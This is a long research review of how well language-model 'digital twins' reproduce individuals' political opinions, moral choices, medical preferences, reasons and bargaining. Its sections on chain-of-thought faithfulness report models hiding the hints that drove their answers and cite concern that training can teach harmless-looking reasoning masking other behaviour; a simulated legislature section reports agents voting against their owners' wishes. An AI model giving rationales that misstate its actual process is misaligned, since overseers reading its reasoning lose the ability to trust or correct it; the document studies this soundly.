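One sign that a twin captures little about its person is that it answers like a model given no information about anyone. The demographic twins gave the same answer as this generic model 75% of the time, but matched their own person only 61% of the time. The combined twins matched the generic model 64% of the time and their own person 73% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that their full twins were still closer to the generic model than to the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from the generic model's by an average of 0.175 and from the person's by 0.252. They think the model's general expectations outweighed the information it had about the individual.

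The tests for stereotyping also gave different results. Peng and colleagues' full twins were closer to the demographic twins than to either the generic model or the people. In Park and colleagues' data, twins built from a short self-description agreed with the demographic prediction 15.6 points more often than with the person, but the combined twins agreed slightly more often with the person.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes in Peng and colleagues' studies. A likely cause is the base model's tendency to answer everything in much the same way, but good guessing also reduces variation. The guesses that minimise squared error have a standard deviation r times as large as people's, where r is the correlation between the guesses and people's answers. With a correlation of 0.20, the best guesses would have only a fifth of the spread. A builder who wants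 the twins to show the full range of opinion must make some of them give more extreme answers than the evidence about the people they represent supports, and will often choose the wrong ones.

Predicting people's answers from too little information can also make their attitudes look too consistent. Suppose that 60% of conservatives oppose each of two policies and that their views on the two are otherwise unrelated. Then 36% of conservatives oppose both. If a model is given only the fact that each person is conservative, and always picks the likelier answer, it will predict that all of them oppose both. A model could produce in this way the exaggerated group differences and near-universal answers that Smith and colleagues found in Pew's synthetic surveys. The predictions are least accurate for people with an unusual mix of views. Giving the model more facts about each person reduces the problem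 because the predictions no longer all depend on the same fact.

The evidence on political bias is mixed. Peng and colleagues' twins were more likely than people to say that others are fair and trustworthy. Their answers also showed more support for regulating hidden fees and less concern about targeted advertising. The team suspects that these differences come from the model's training text or the later training on human feedback. Park and colleagues tested 92 questions related to ideology and found almost no overall lean. Demographic twins leaned 0.03 standard deviations to the left, and combined ones leaned 0.01 to the right. The two studies' results are compatible because errors to the left on one subject can cancel errors to the right on another. The Swiss agents that Berdoz and colleagues trained drifted to the right, so a builder can't assume that a twin's errors will lean left.

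Excess rationality was the hardest distortion to reduce. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to correctly answer factual questions that the people they modeled got wrong. The twins also resisted some biases, such as switching between two products when an irrelevant third is added. They did not show the usual preference for a default option in a new experiment, but showed it strongly in a classic one, probably because the model had learned the result from its training data.

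In Park and colleagues' games, participants made choices such as how much of $5 to share with a stranger. The participants' simulated twins made choices that were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. Prompting the twins with interviews and survey answers did not help, and no prompted twin clearly beat predicting the average choice for everyone. Twins trained on other participants' choices were too generous instead, and nearly all of them made the same choice.

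Part of the cause may be post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* cites work by Binz and colleagues in which post-training made several families of models behave less like people. A twin that draws on more information than its owner has may also reach political conclusions that the owner would reach only with that information. This might be useful in an adviser, but it is an error in a model of what the person thinks now.

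The exaggerated experimental effects also matter because a position includes how a person would respond to new circumstances. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing home employee who had switched patients' medicines, either by accident or on purpose. Across the five experiments, changing the description typically affected the combined twins about five times as much as it affected people. The twins got the relative sizes of the five effects nearly right, with a correlation of 0.92. But in one experiment, demographic twins showed a clear effect even though the effect among people was indistinguishable from zero.

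The twins were more accurate for some groups than for others, and richer data narrowed some of these gaps but widened another. The demographic twins' accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. For the combined twins, which had richer data, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered on the retest. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

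### The order of facts in the prompt

A model's prediction of a person's survey answers should not depend on whether the prompt mentions their age before or after their party. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 language models for sensitivity to order and other weaknesses, comparing their predictions with answers to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large US political survey. Reordering the facts in a prompt without changing their wording could change the estimated public support for a policy by ten points or more.

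The effect on individuals is at least as large. If estimated support rises from 40% to 52%, at least 12% of the simulated people must have switched sides, and more may have if some switched in the opposite direction. They switched even though the builder changed only how the facts were arranged. Question order affects human answers too, but in that case the person has heard something different before answering.

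Shor and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on party to infer policy opinions and did much worse for people with uncommon combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. Larger commercial models were generally more accurate, but the researchers did not see enough improvement over time to expect newer models to solve these problems.

The order of the answer options can also affect a model's answers, as it did for most of the models in the Brazilian study. *Synthetic Personalities* cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time when the options were labeled with letters and 54% when they were labeled with symbols.

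The models in Shor and colleagues' tests worked from short profiles. A twin given a long interview has more evidence, so it may be less sensitive to the order of the facts. A builder could check by shuffling the facts and asking the same questions again. Repeating the prompt unchanged would not reveal this sensitivity.

### Twins from existing panel surveys

Both large studies collected data specifically for this kind of research, which is expensive to do. *Synthetic Personalities*, by Leonard Kinzinger and Jochen Hartmann of the Technical University of Munich, instead used existing data from the German Socio-Economic Panel. The panel has surveyed people repeatedly for 41 years, and its 2023 round alone contains more than 900 answers per person. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants and tested them on 183 held-out questions.

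One study compared 60 ways of building a "twin", a model set up to answer as a particular person would. It combined three open-weight models, five amounts of information about the person, two ways of presenting that information, and answers with or without explicit reasoning. The best accuracy was 78.8%, using the same distance measure as Peng and colleagues. The best rank-order correlation across people was 0.59, which means the twins would put two people in the right order roughly 70% of the time.

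More information helped, but with diminishing returns. The most informative three quarters of the questions provided most of the benefit. When the twins had all the information, they were more accurate with a plain record of past questions and answers than with a written summary of the person. Explicit reasoning improved how the twins ranked people relative to one another, but did not bring the twins' answers closer to those people's own.

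The correlation of 0.59 is three times what Peng and colleagues found, on a similar measure and with smaller, open-weight models. But the panel covers topics such as employment, family, household equipment and use of time, where one answer often predicts another. For example, a good deal about someone's free time can be inferred from their working hours. The result shows that ordinary survey records can be used to build a useful twin, but it is weaker evidence that such a twin would reproduce its owner's political views accurately.

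*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households repeatedly, to build each twin from a person's earlier answers and compare it with that person's later ones. Unlike in a single survey, the mood of one day can't influence both the answers used to build the twin and those used to test it. The twin also has to account for any real changes in the person's views.

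### Why the two large studies disagree

Both teams compared their twins with a demographic baseline, so differences in scoring can't explain the whole disagreement. Richer information raised the score by 12.4 percentage points over that baseline in Park and colleagues' test, but barely improved accuracy in Peng and colleagues' test.

A better model explains at most part of the difference between the two studies' results. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4.1. An earlier version of their study used GPT-4o and had normalised accuracies of 86% for combined twins and 74% for demographic ones, according to the figures in *Synthetic Personalities*. The combined twins therefore closed about 46% of the gap between the demographic twins and 100%, compared with 65% in the current version, so newer models may have helped. But GPT-4o already gained a lot from the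 interviews and surveys. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and their highest correlation was still only 0.23.

Both teams also tested boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method that learns from other participants how answers to some questions predict the answer to another. On Park and colleagues' data, trees given demographic facts and other survey answers scored 72.6%, almost the same as the combined twins. On Peng and colleagues' data, the trees' correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29, even after training on 650 people's answers to the question being predicted. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it suggests that the 500 answers contained little information about the new outcomes.

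The two studies' results may differ because of how closely the questions resembled the information the twins were given. Park and colleagues' twins predicted some General Social Survey answers from others in the same survey, together with an interview about the person's life and views. Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict opinions about privacy or hiring from personality tests, reasoning puzzles and a pricing study. In an earlier test that Peng and colleagues describe, twins from the same dataset predicted held-out answers within it with a normalised accuracy of 88%. That looks much closer to Park and colleagues' result, though the test had no demographic baseline, so the figure may overstate how well the twins represented individuals.

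Familiar questions may help too. Researchers have used the General Social Survey since 1972, and a model's training data probably includes a great deal about which answers to it go together. Those patterns aren't enough by themselves, since the demographic twins scored only 60.4%. But a model may connect an interview to a question about government spending more easily than to a newly invented scenario.

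Peng and colleagues also chose outcomes from many fields, and some of these outcomes may be hard to predict from any reasonable amount of information. Correlations were lower on political topics and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The second result is a particular worry for moral and political twins, because the views people hesitate to admit may be among those that set them apart from their group.

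A twin that votes on bills would have to answer both kinds of question. If its owner has already discussed rents, landlords and the role of government, predicting her vote on a new rent control bill is similar to the General Social Survey test, and the twin has a fair chance of doing better than it would from her demographics alone. If she has only filled in personality tests, the twin will probably vote much as it would for anyone else of her age, education and party.

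## How well models reproduce one person's moral judgments

Someone deciding which of two patients should get a donated kidney has no party position to follow. They may weigh the patients' ages, children and drinking habits against one another, or refuse to choose. A digital twin of that person would have to weigh these factors or refuse to choose in the same cases as the person does.

There is far less evidence on how well models reproduce a person's moral judgments than on how well they reproduce political opinions. The two largest survey tests covered more than 2,800 people in total, on subjects from privacy to government spending. The nearest equivalent for moral judgments about particular cases is an experiment in which 132 people all made the same kind of hypothetical decision. Surveys ask about moral issues such as premarital sex, but the answers show little about how someone would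 trade one value against another.

### Different weights, same choice

Researchers often model a choice between two patients as a weighted sum. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, use a standard version called the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = Σ wⱼ × (aⱼ − bⱼ)

Here P is the probability that the person picks the first patient, aⱼ and bⱼ are the two patients' values on feature j, and wⱼ is how much that feature matters to the person. When the total is zero, both choices are equally likely.

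Suppose Ruth and Tom use these weights:

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Each ten years younger | +1 | +0.25 |
| Each dependent child | +0.25 | +1 |
| Each daily alcoholic drink | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One patient is 35, has two children and used to have two drinks a day. The other is 55, has no children and doesn't drink. For Ruth, the younger patient is ahead by 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, mostly because of age. For Tom, the lead is also 1.5 (0.5 + 2 − 1), but mostly because of the children. Each has an 82% chance of picking the younger patient.

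If the two children belong to the older patient instead, Ruth's total falls to 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so she still leans towards the younger patient, choosing them 62% of the time. Tom's falls to 0.5 − 2 − 1 = −2.5, so he picks the older patient 92% of the time. A twin given only their first choices could not have predicted that they would disagree.

### Predicting twenty choices from twenty others

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could work out such differences from examples. It used data from 132 people who each made 40 choices between patients described by age, drinking and number of dependants. The patients' details were random, and each person had a different set of cases. Eight language models saw 20 of a person's choices and predicted the other 20 as if they were that person. The models also made predictions without any examples.

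For comparison, the researchers fitted two conventional programs to each person's 20 choices: a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a small neural network. In a second version of the experiment, people could also choose to flip a coin.

| Predictor | Must choose: no examples | Must choose: 20 examples | Coin flip allowed: no examples | Coin flip allowed: 20 examples |
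|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight language models | 58.6% | 58.4% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (largest gain) | 58.5% | 64.2% | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (largest loss) | 59.9% | 54.4% | 48.2% | 43.3% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% | – | 71.1% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% | – | 76.1% |

When the person had to choose, seeing how they had decided 20 similar cases did not, on average, help the language models predict their next 20 decisions. The examples changed some of the models' answers but did not reliably bring them closer to the person's. The neural network's score shows that the examples contained plenty of useful information.

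Some of that information was about people in general. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues pooled 30 choices from each person, trained models on them, and tested the models on everyone's remaining 10. The prompts described the patients but not the person choosing, so the models could learn only what people tend to have in common. A neural network trained this way still scored 76.6%, and a decision tree scored 77.6%. One language model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58.0% before this training to 76.7% after.

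A rule for people in general therefore gets about 77% of the forced choices right, and the network fitted to one person gets about six points more. When coin flips were allowed, the personal network led the pooled one by about ten points, perhaps because people differ in how readily they flip. These comparisons are rough because the pooled and personal tests used different splits of the data. But they suggest that the prompted models, at 58%, had not picked up the pattern common to most people, let alone the differences between individuals.

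Personal models also did better in other kidney studies. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), models fitted to one person's choices beat group-level models on two datasets. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on many people's pooled choices, and it made more errors than small neural networks fitted to each person's choices.

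The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved most, was among the newest. Current models may make better use of the examples. Dickerson and colleagues also didn't train a language model on one person's choices, which Berdoz and colleagues did for political opinions. The result is therefore evidence against prompting these particular models with a list of past choices, but weak evidence about what training on one person could achieve.

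The models may have failed partly because some of them applied rigid rules. In another dataset, 289 people compared every pairing of eight types of patient, who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People usually put age ahead of drinking, but they could favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker. A twin that follows such a rule can't represent Ruth or Tom, because both would trade some of one value for enough of another.

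### Declining to choose

When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip to decide which of two patients should get a kidney, people chose it in most kinds of cases, while the language models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less than people. The researchers also tried rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but this made little difference overall.

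Training on people's choices made the models flip a coin more often instead of choosing, but mostly not in the cases the person found too hard to decide. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models made a choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

People who choose a coin flip can also hold quite different positions. Tom might flip because his total is close to zero, while someone else might flip in every case because she thinks nobody should rank patients by their drinking or their children. If the two patients' details changed enough, Tom would choose one of them, but she would still flip. A twin has to reflect this difference to represent either person, and it can't be inferred from the coin flip alone.

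### Whether people repeat their own choices

The neural network's 82% may be close to the best possible score or well below it, depending on how consistently people decide. Boerstler and colleagues measured that consistency by giving people 60 kidney cases per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. They analysed responses from 52 people in the larger of the two studies.

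When nearly everyone agreed on a case, people repeated their choice more than 99% of the time. On three cases that divided people, they gave their more common answer 86% to 88% of the time. Allowing for how much this varied from person to person, two answers from the same person to the same case would match about 80% to 83% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six cases.

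The changes seem to come more from close decisions than from carelessness. The smaller the gap between two patients' weighted scores for a given person, the more often that person switched. Ruth would often reverse a decision like her second one, where the total was only 0.5. People seemed to answer carefully, since a pop-up asked them to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice.

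A person's moral weights are hard to learn from their choices. In easy cases, many different weights lead to the same choice, so the choice reveals little about the person's weights. Close cases are more informative, but they are also where people contradict themselves.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. Even for an artificial decision-maker that followed one fixed rule, the models agreed on only about 88%, because 60 choices are too few to recover a rule exactly. The gap between 80% and 74% probably understates how distinctive people are, because the models compared between people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error. Still, the small gap is consistent with the modest advantage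 of personal models over pooled ones.

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some people's fitted weights also shifted. Among the most consistent respondents, the weights gradually concentrated on the feature they cared about most. Another 153 people had both unstable answers and unstable weights. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 points higher for this group than for the most stable group, and its predictions for the unstable group usually got worse over time.

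Someone building a twin would want to know why the person's weights changed. People who come to rely on one feature may be tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what matters to them. Their earlier choices represent them better in the first case, and their later choices do in the second. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show which explanation is right. They call for data on people's reasons as well, but the choice-blindness experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for choices they never made.

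### Patients who can no longer speak for themselves

Some bioethicists want to use such predictions in hospitals. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive by tube feeding. In many countries, relatives in this situation are supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what they themselves think best.

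Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatment a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which they were wrong in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues write that relatives' accuracy is "only slightly greater than chance" when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the model would use facts such as age, sex, education and religion. Critics objected that even a correct guess would fail to respect the patient's autonomy if it came from other people's preferences.

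Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version that would instead use a language model trained on material from the patient, such as e-mails, medical records, questionnaire answers and choices between hypothetical treatments. Relatives could supply further information. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly they would want it, and how much say they would want their family to have.

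The best empirical test so far comes from two of the proposal's critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, and their colleagues. Their prototype predicted treatment preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. That is similar to or slightly better than typical estimates for relatives. But the prototype used other machine-learning methods rather than a language model trained on one patient's writing, and Earp and colleagues had not finished their own prototype. The accuracy also needs to be compared with that of predictions from demographics alone, since Earp and colleagues cite evidence that basic demographic facts might predict preferences as well as relatives do.

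Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the proposal and both studies of repeated kidney choices, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc. The kidney studies suggest that predicting people's preferences is difficult.

### The dispute over personalised predictors

Starke and Jox warn that a language model might revert to the views most common in its original training data, even after further training on the patient's own material. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how strongly the personal material affects the model, and that only experiments can show how well this works. The kidney results give a concrete reason for Starke and Jox's worry, because the prompted models mostly failed to use the directly relevant choices they were given, whereas a patient's e-mails may never mention tube feeding.

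Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's records contain relevant evidence of her wishes, doctors and relatives can read it for themselves, with more of its context. On this argument, a model without such evidence can at best offer what similar people want, in words that sound like hers.

Earp and colleagues defend their proposal with an example that illustrates the first half of the dilemma. A model might support its prediction by citing an e-mail in which a patient named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. That would be useful, but a search tool could find the e-mail without imitating John.

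The second half is less convincing, because personal evidence can help predict a choice without stating it. None of the 20 kidney choices showed what a person would do in the next case, and Ruth's weights would not have been obvious from reading them. The small neural network still used them to predict new choices better than a general rule did. A predictor might do the same for a patient who had made a few dozen choices between hypothetical treatments. This supports collecting such choices in advance more than it supports training a language model on old e-mails.

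Even then, the real situation might differ from the hypothetical ones in ways that matter to the patient. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered moral dilemmas, for example by replacing strangers with family members, and compared the responses of 22 language models with the pooled answers of 132 people (not the people in the kidney study). The models that best matched people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers as people did. People's answers changed most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, while most models' answers changed most when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule. Because the comparison was with a group, it does not show how well a model would follow changes in one person's judgments.

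Critics also argue that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't demand this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports that his wife wouldn't want a treatment, doctors can respect her wishes even if he never understood why. This reply is fair when she told him what she wanted, but weaker when a model has inferred her wish from other things she wrote, because her reasons then help show whether the inference is right.

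Social media posts are a particularly doubtful source because people choose what to show there. Earp and colleagues accept this but note that people may also present themselves favourably in formal conversations about end-of-life care. They would let patients exclude any source from the model.

The model's predictions are also hard to test, because an unconscious patient can't say whether they were right. Earp and colleagues suggest asking healthy people about hypothetical illnesses and comparing their answers with predictions from the model and from relatives. Where possible, researchers could also study people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. Neither test would prove what a particular patient wanted, but tests of relatives' predictions have the same limitation.

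Opponents add that a predictor would have to be much more accurate than relatives to justify its cost and the risks to privacy. Earp and colleagues concede that higher accuracy would be the best argument for building one. But they think a predictor no more accurate than relatives could still help patients who have no relatives and relieve families who dread making the decision alone.

That relief could be misplaced if the model sounds more certain than the patient was. In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues suggest having the model state how confident it is, partly because some patients are unsure what they would want. In the kidney study, models learned from training to express indecision, but mostly when the person had made up their mind.

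## Whether a model captures a person's reasons, priorities and strength of conviction

Berdoz and colleagues trained a model on a right-leaning American's survey answers. Its output matched the respondent's view that unequal chances in life are no great problem, but added an argument about incentives that did not come from the respondent. The rationale also included the claims that everyone should have basic necessities and opportunities to improve themselves, and that fairly equal countries have still had poverty and stagnation. This reasoning probably combines arguments that a larger model wrote for the first stage of training with what the base model already contained.

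### What a wrong reason costs

The rationale implies more about the respondent's views than the answer does. Someone who wants everyone to have basic necessities has a reason to support a guaranteed minimum income. If the respondent actually believes that governments should not even out people's chances, they would oppose one. If they were simply resigned to unfairness, good evidence that a school programme reduces it might persuade them to support the programme, but that evidence would not answer the argument about incentives. So a twin that relied on the invented reasons could mispredict the respondent's views on both policies, even though it got the original answer right.

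People also need reasons and priorities to decide what to give up. Suppose two voters both support a housing bill and a bus bill, and a legislator offers to back the housing bill in exchange for a vote against the bus bill. The voter who mainly wants more housing might accept, while the one who takes the bus to work should probably refuse. Because their votes are the same, a twin based only on those votes can't represent this difference.

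In a debate, a twin mostly contributes reasons. If an opponent shows that inequality doesn't make people work harder, a twin arguing from incentives should concede the point, even though its owner may hold the view for unrelated reasons. Some of the rationales that Berdoz and colleagues publish would cause problems even before an opponent challenged them. An agent for a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power stations because they might undermine Switzerland's commitment to the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons. Another agent, asked about same-sex marriage, began demanding prostitution-free areas and then answered yes. Most of the rationales stayed on topic and fitted the answer, but a rationale can do both without giving the owner's own reasons.

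### Reasons, rationales and processes

A person's reasons, the rationale a model writes and the process that produced the model's answer are three different things. Which of them need to match depends on what the model is for. If it argues in public on the person's behalf, its rationale needs to match the person's reasons. If it votes on new bills, its process has to respond to the facts that would influence the person's vote, whatever rationale it writes. If the person supervises the model by reading its rationales, these have to reflect the process.

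A man might oppose a power station because of its price. A language model prompted to answer for him also opposes it and writes that the station is too expensive, but its answer depended on a line in the prompt naming his party. He reads the rationale and is satisfied. When the price halves, he changes his mind, but the model still votes no and gives safety as the reason.

*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared homeowners' stated reasons with those of digital twins built from interviews with them. The study was about windows and doors, so the results may not carry over to politics. After an interview of about half an hour, each homeowner rated two mailers and two commercials, ranked two sets of three advertising claims, and explained each response. The twins gave their own ratings, rankings and explanations. A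 language model then scored, from 0 to 4, how closely each twin's explanation followed the person's logic and priorities.

Twins whose explanations more closely matched the person's own also predicted that person's responses better. In the main analysis, which covered 139 people, each extra point for matching explanations was associated with a rise of 0.085 in the accuracy of the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, even after allowing for how much relevant information the interview contained. This may be partly because some people are easier to predict in every respect. Deng and colleagues then tested the link more directly by giving each twin the person's own explanation of the response it had to predict. The share of pairs of claims that the twins put in the right order rose from about two thirds to about four fifths, while the accuracy of their ratings improved much less, from 0.79 to 0.82.

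Some of this gain was almost automatic, since people who explain a ranking often mention which claim they liked best. But it makes sense that reasons helped most with ranking, which forces people to weigh one thing against another. The twins' explanations of the mailers were also more analytical than people's, averaging 2.2 compared with 1.3 on a scale from intuitive (0) to analytical (4). People tended to react to what they saw, while twins drew on facts from the interview. Likewise, if a voter dislikes a bill because she distrusts its sponsor, her twin may give an analysis of the policy instead.

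### How far written reasoning reflects the process

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that this text can differ from the computation behind the answer. In one case, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

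Experiments with hints bear more directly on twins. Researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt, and models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A twin's prompt often contains a strong hint too, the owner's party. If models treat party the way they treated the suggested answers, a twin could follow the party line but give a long explanation based on costs, without mentioning the party.

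Those two models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. Written reasoning also tends to reflect how a model reached its answer when the model needs to write out the steps, as in a long calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, but also a finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A yes-or-no question about a familiar policy requires no long calculation, so a twin's rationale may have little to do with its vote.

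*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a model's explanation of itself is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and finds that such explanations do help. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes a related test in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should. This standard suits the owner of a twin, who needs to know what would change its vote but not how the computation works. Passing such a test would show that the rationale describes the twin correctly, but the twin might still differ from its owner.

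People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too, as the choice-blindness experiments showed. Barez and colleagues still think it fair to hold models to a higher standard, partly because training can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else. Because both kinds of account are unreliable, agreement between a twin's rationale and its owner's explanation is weak evidence that the twin has captured the owner's reasons. Both may just be plausible things to say. It would be stronger evidence if the same change in the facts changed both the twin's position and the owner's.

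### Thirty agents in a legislature

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how the Stanford class that tested its agents on ten shareholder votes put them into a simulated legislature the following week. The organisers chose the three proposals that had divided the class most and gave each of the 30 agents 100 tokens. Agents could vote, make public statements, and offer or accept tokens in exchange for votes. On every turn, an agent's prompt included everything that had happened, the current tally, the offers made to it and its remaining tokens. Students could watch their agents' private logs but couldn't redirect or overrule the agents. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced it, whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

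One agent voted against its student's wishes on all three proposals, made no deals and gave no clear reasons. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. The student suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. Many agents spent tokens on others that were already voting their way. This can make sense if a rival might otherwise buy the vote, but the organisers saw no sign that the agents had reasoned this way.

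One agent did better by selling its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spending the tokens on the other two. The student said this was what he would have wanted from a strategic legislator. Nobody had told the agent to trade votes by importance, and the organisers acknowledge that it may have been a fluke.

They concluded that an agent needs to know what its owner would fight for, what they would trade away and where they would refuse to give in, and that almost none of the agents had been built to know this. The conclusion is plausible, but one run with three proposals and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, can't establish it. Some of the failures might have happened without any bargaining. The agents had been wrong on 38% of the earlier votes. If errors are independent, each agent had about a 5% chance (0.38³) of getting all three proposals wrong, so one or two of the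 30 should do so by chance. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, which gave the agents little reason to spend them well.

Missing priorities may not be the whole explanation either, because a twin with a perfect list of its owner's priorities could still concede what matters most to its owner. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied models negotiating over several items that were worth different amounts to each side. The agents worked out what the other side wanted, but they did not reliably use this to gain more of what mattered most to their own side. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual moves look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient.

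### Holding a position under pressure

The agent that switched sides raises the question of how firmly agents keep to their positions. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents with assigned personas debated each other 362 times under a neutral moderator. Nobody told them to reach agreement, yet after three rounds their positions were very similar, averaging 0.88 on a measure of closeness in meaning, and longer debates brought them closer. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, so larger models may keep to their positions better.

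An agent that gives in to a majority may still retain its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested agents that first answered alone and then met a majority with a different answer. In three of the four models, the internal activity of agents that gave in still contained the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Strengthening that signal restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in a Gemma model. The questions were not political, but the result suggests that a twin could contain accurate information about its owner's view and still vote the other way because the other agents did.

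Making twins harder to persuade would not solve this, because people differ in how firmly they hold their views. If someone would change her mind after hearing a farmer describe the effects of a water bill, her twin should too. If she would hold out against a majority that offers no arguments, so should her twin. A survey answer of "strongly agree" doesn't show which kinds of pressure would change her mind, and most twins are based on little more than such answers.

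### The sceptical case

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that the underlying cause of such failures is that language models are trained on sequences of words. They expect a model to respond sensibly to text that resembles its training data, but see no guarantee that it will treat questions alike when they mean the same thing and differently when they don't.

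They tested this with 30 moral scenarios on which earlier research had found that GPT-3.5's ratings closely matched people's. They changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. These are some of the average ratings before and after the change:

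| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner (key) | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
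| Helping a man in a wheelchair across (into) a busy intersection | 3.3 → 1.8 | 3.8 → 3.6 |

Across all 30 scenarios, rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 for GPT-3.5 and 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved about as much as Llama's. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones.

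All four models are now old, and current ones may well distinguish "rightfully" from "wrongfully". Llama and Centaur already responded more to the changes, and one of the tests found no reliable difference between them and people. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. People on average approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, so some of them had probably missed the changed word too. The study also compared averages, so it doesn't show whether a model given information about one person would respond to the changes as that person does.

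The theoretical argument applies beyond these four models. Schröder and colleagues cite a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. Any efficiently trained model must therefore fail on some inputs. A twin doesn't have to succeed on every input, but its owner would want to know where it fails, and the proof doesn't identify those inputs.

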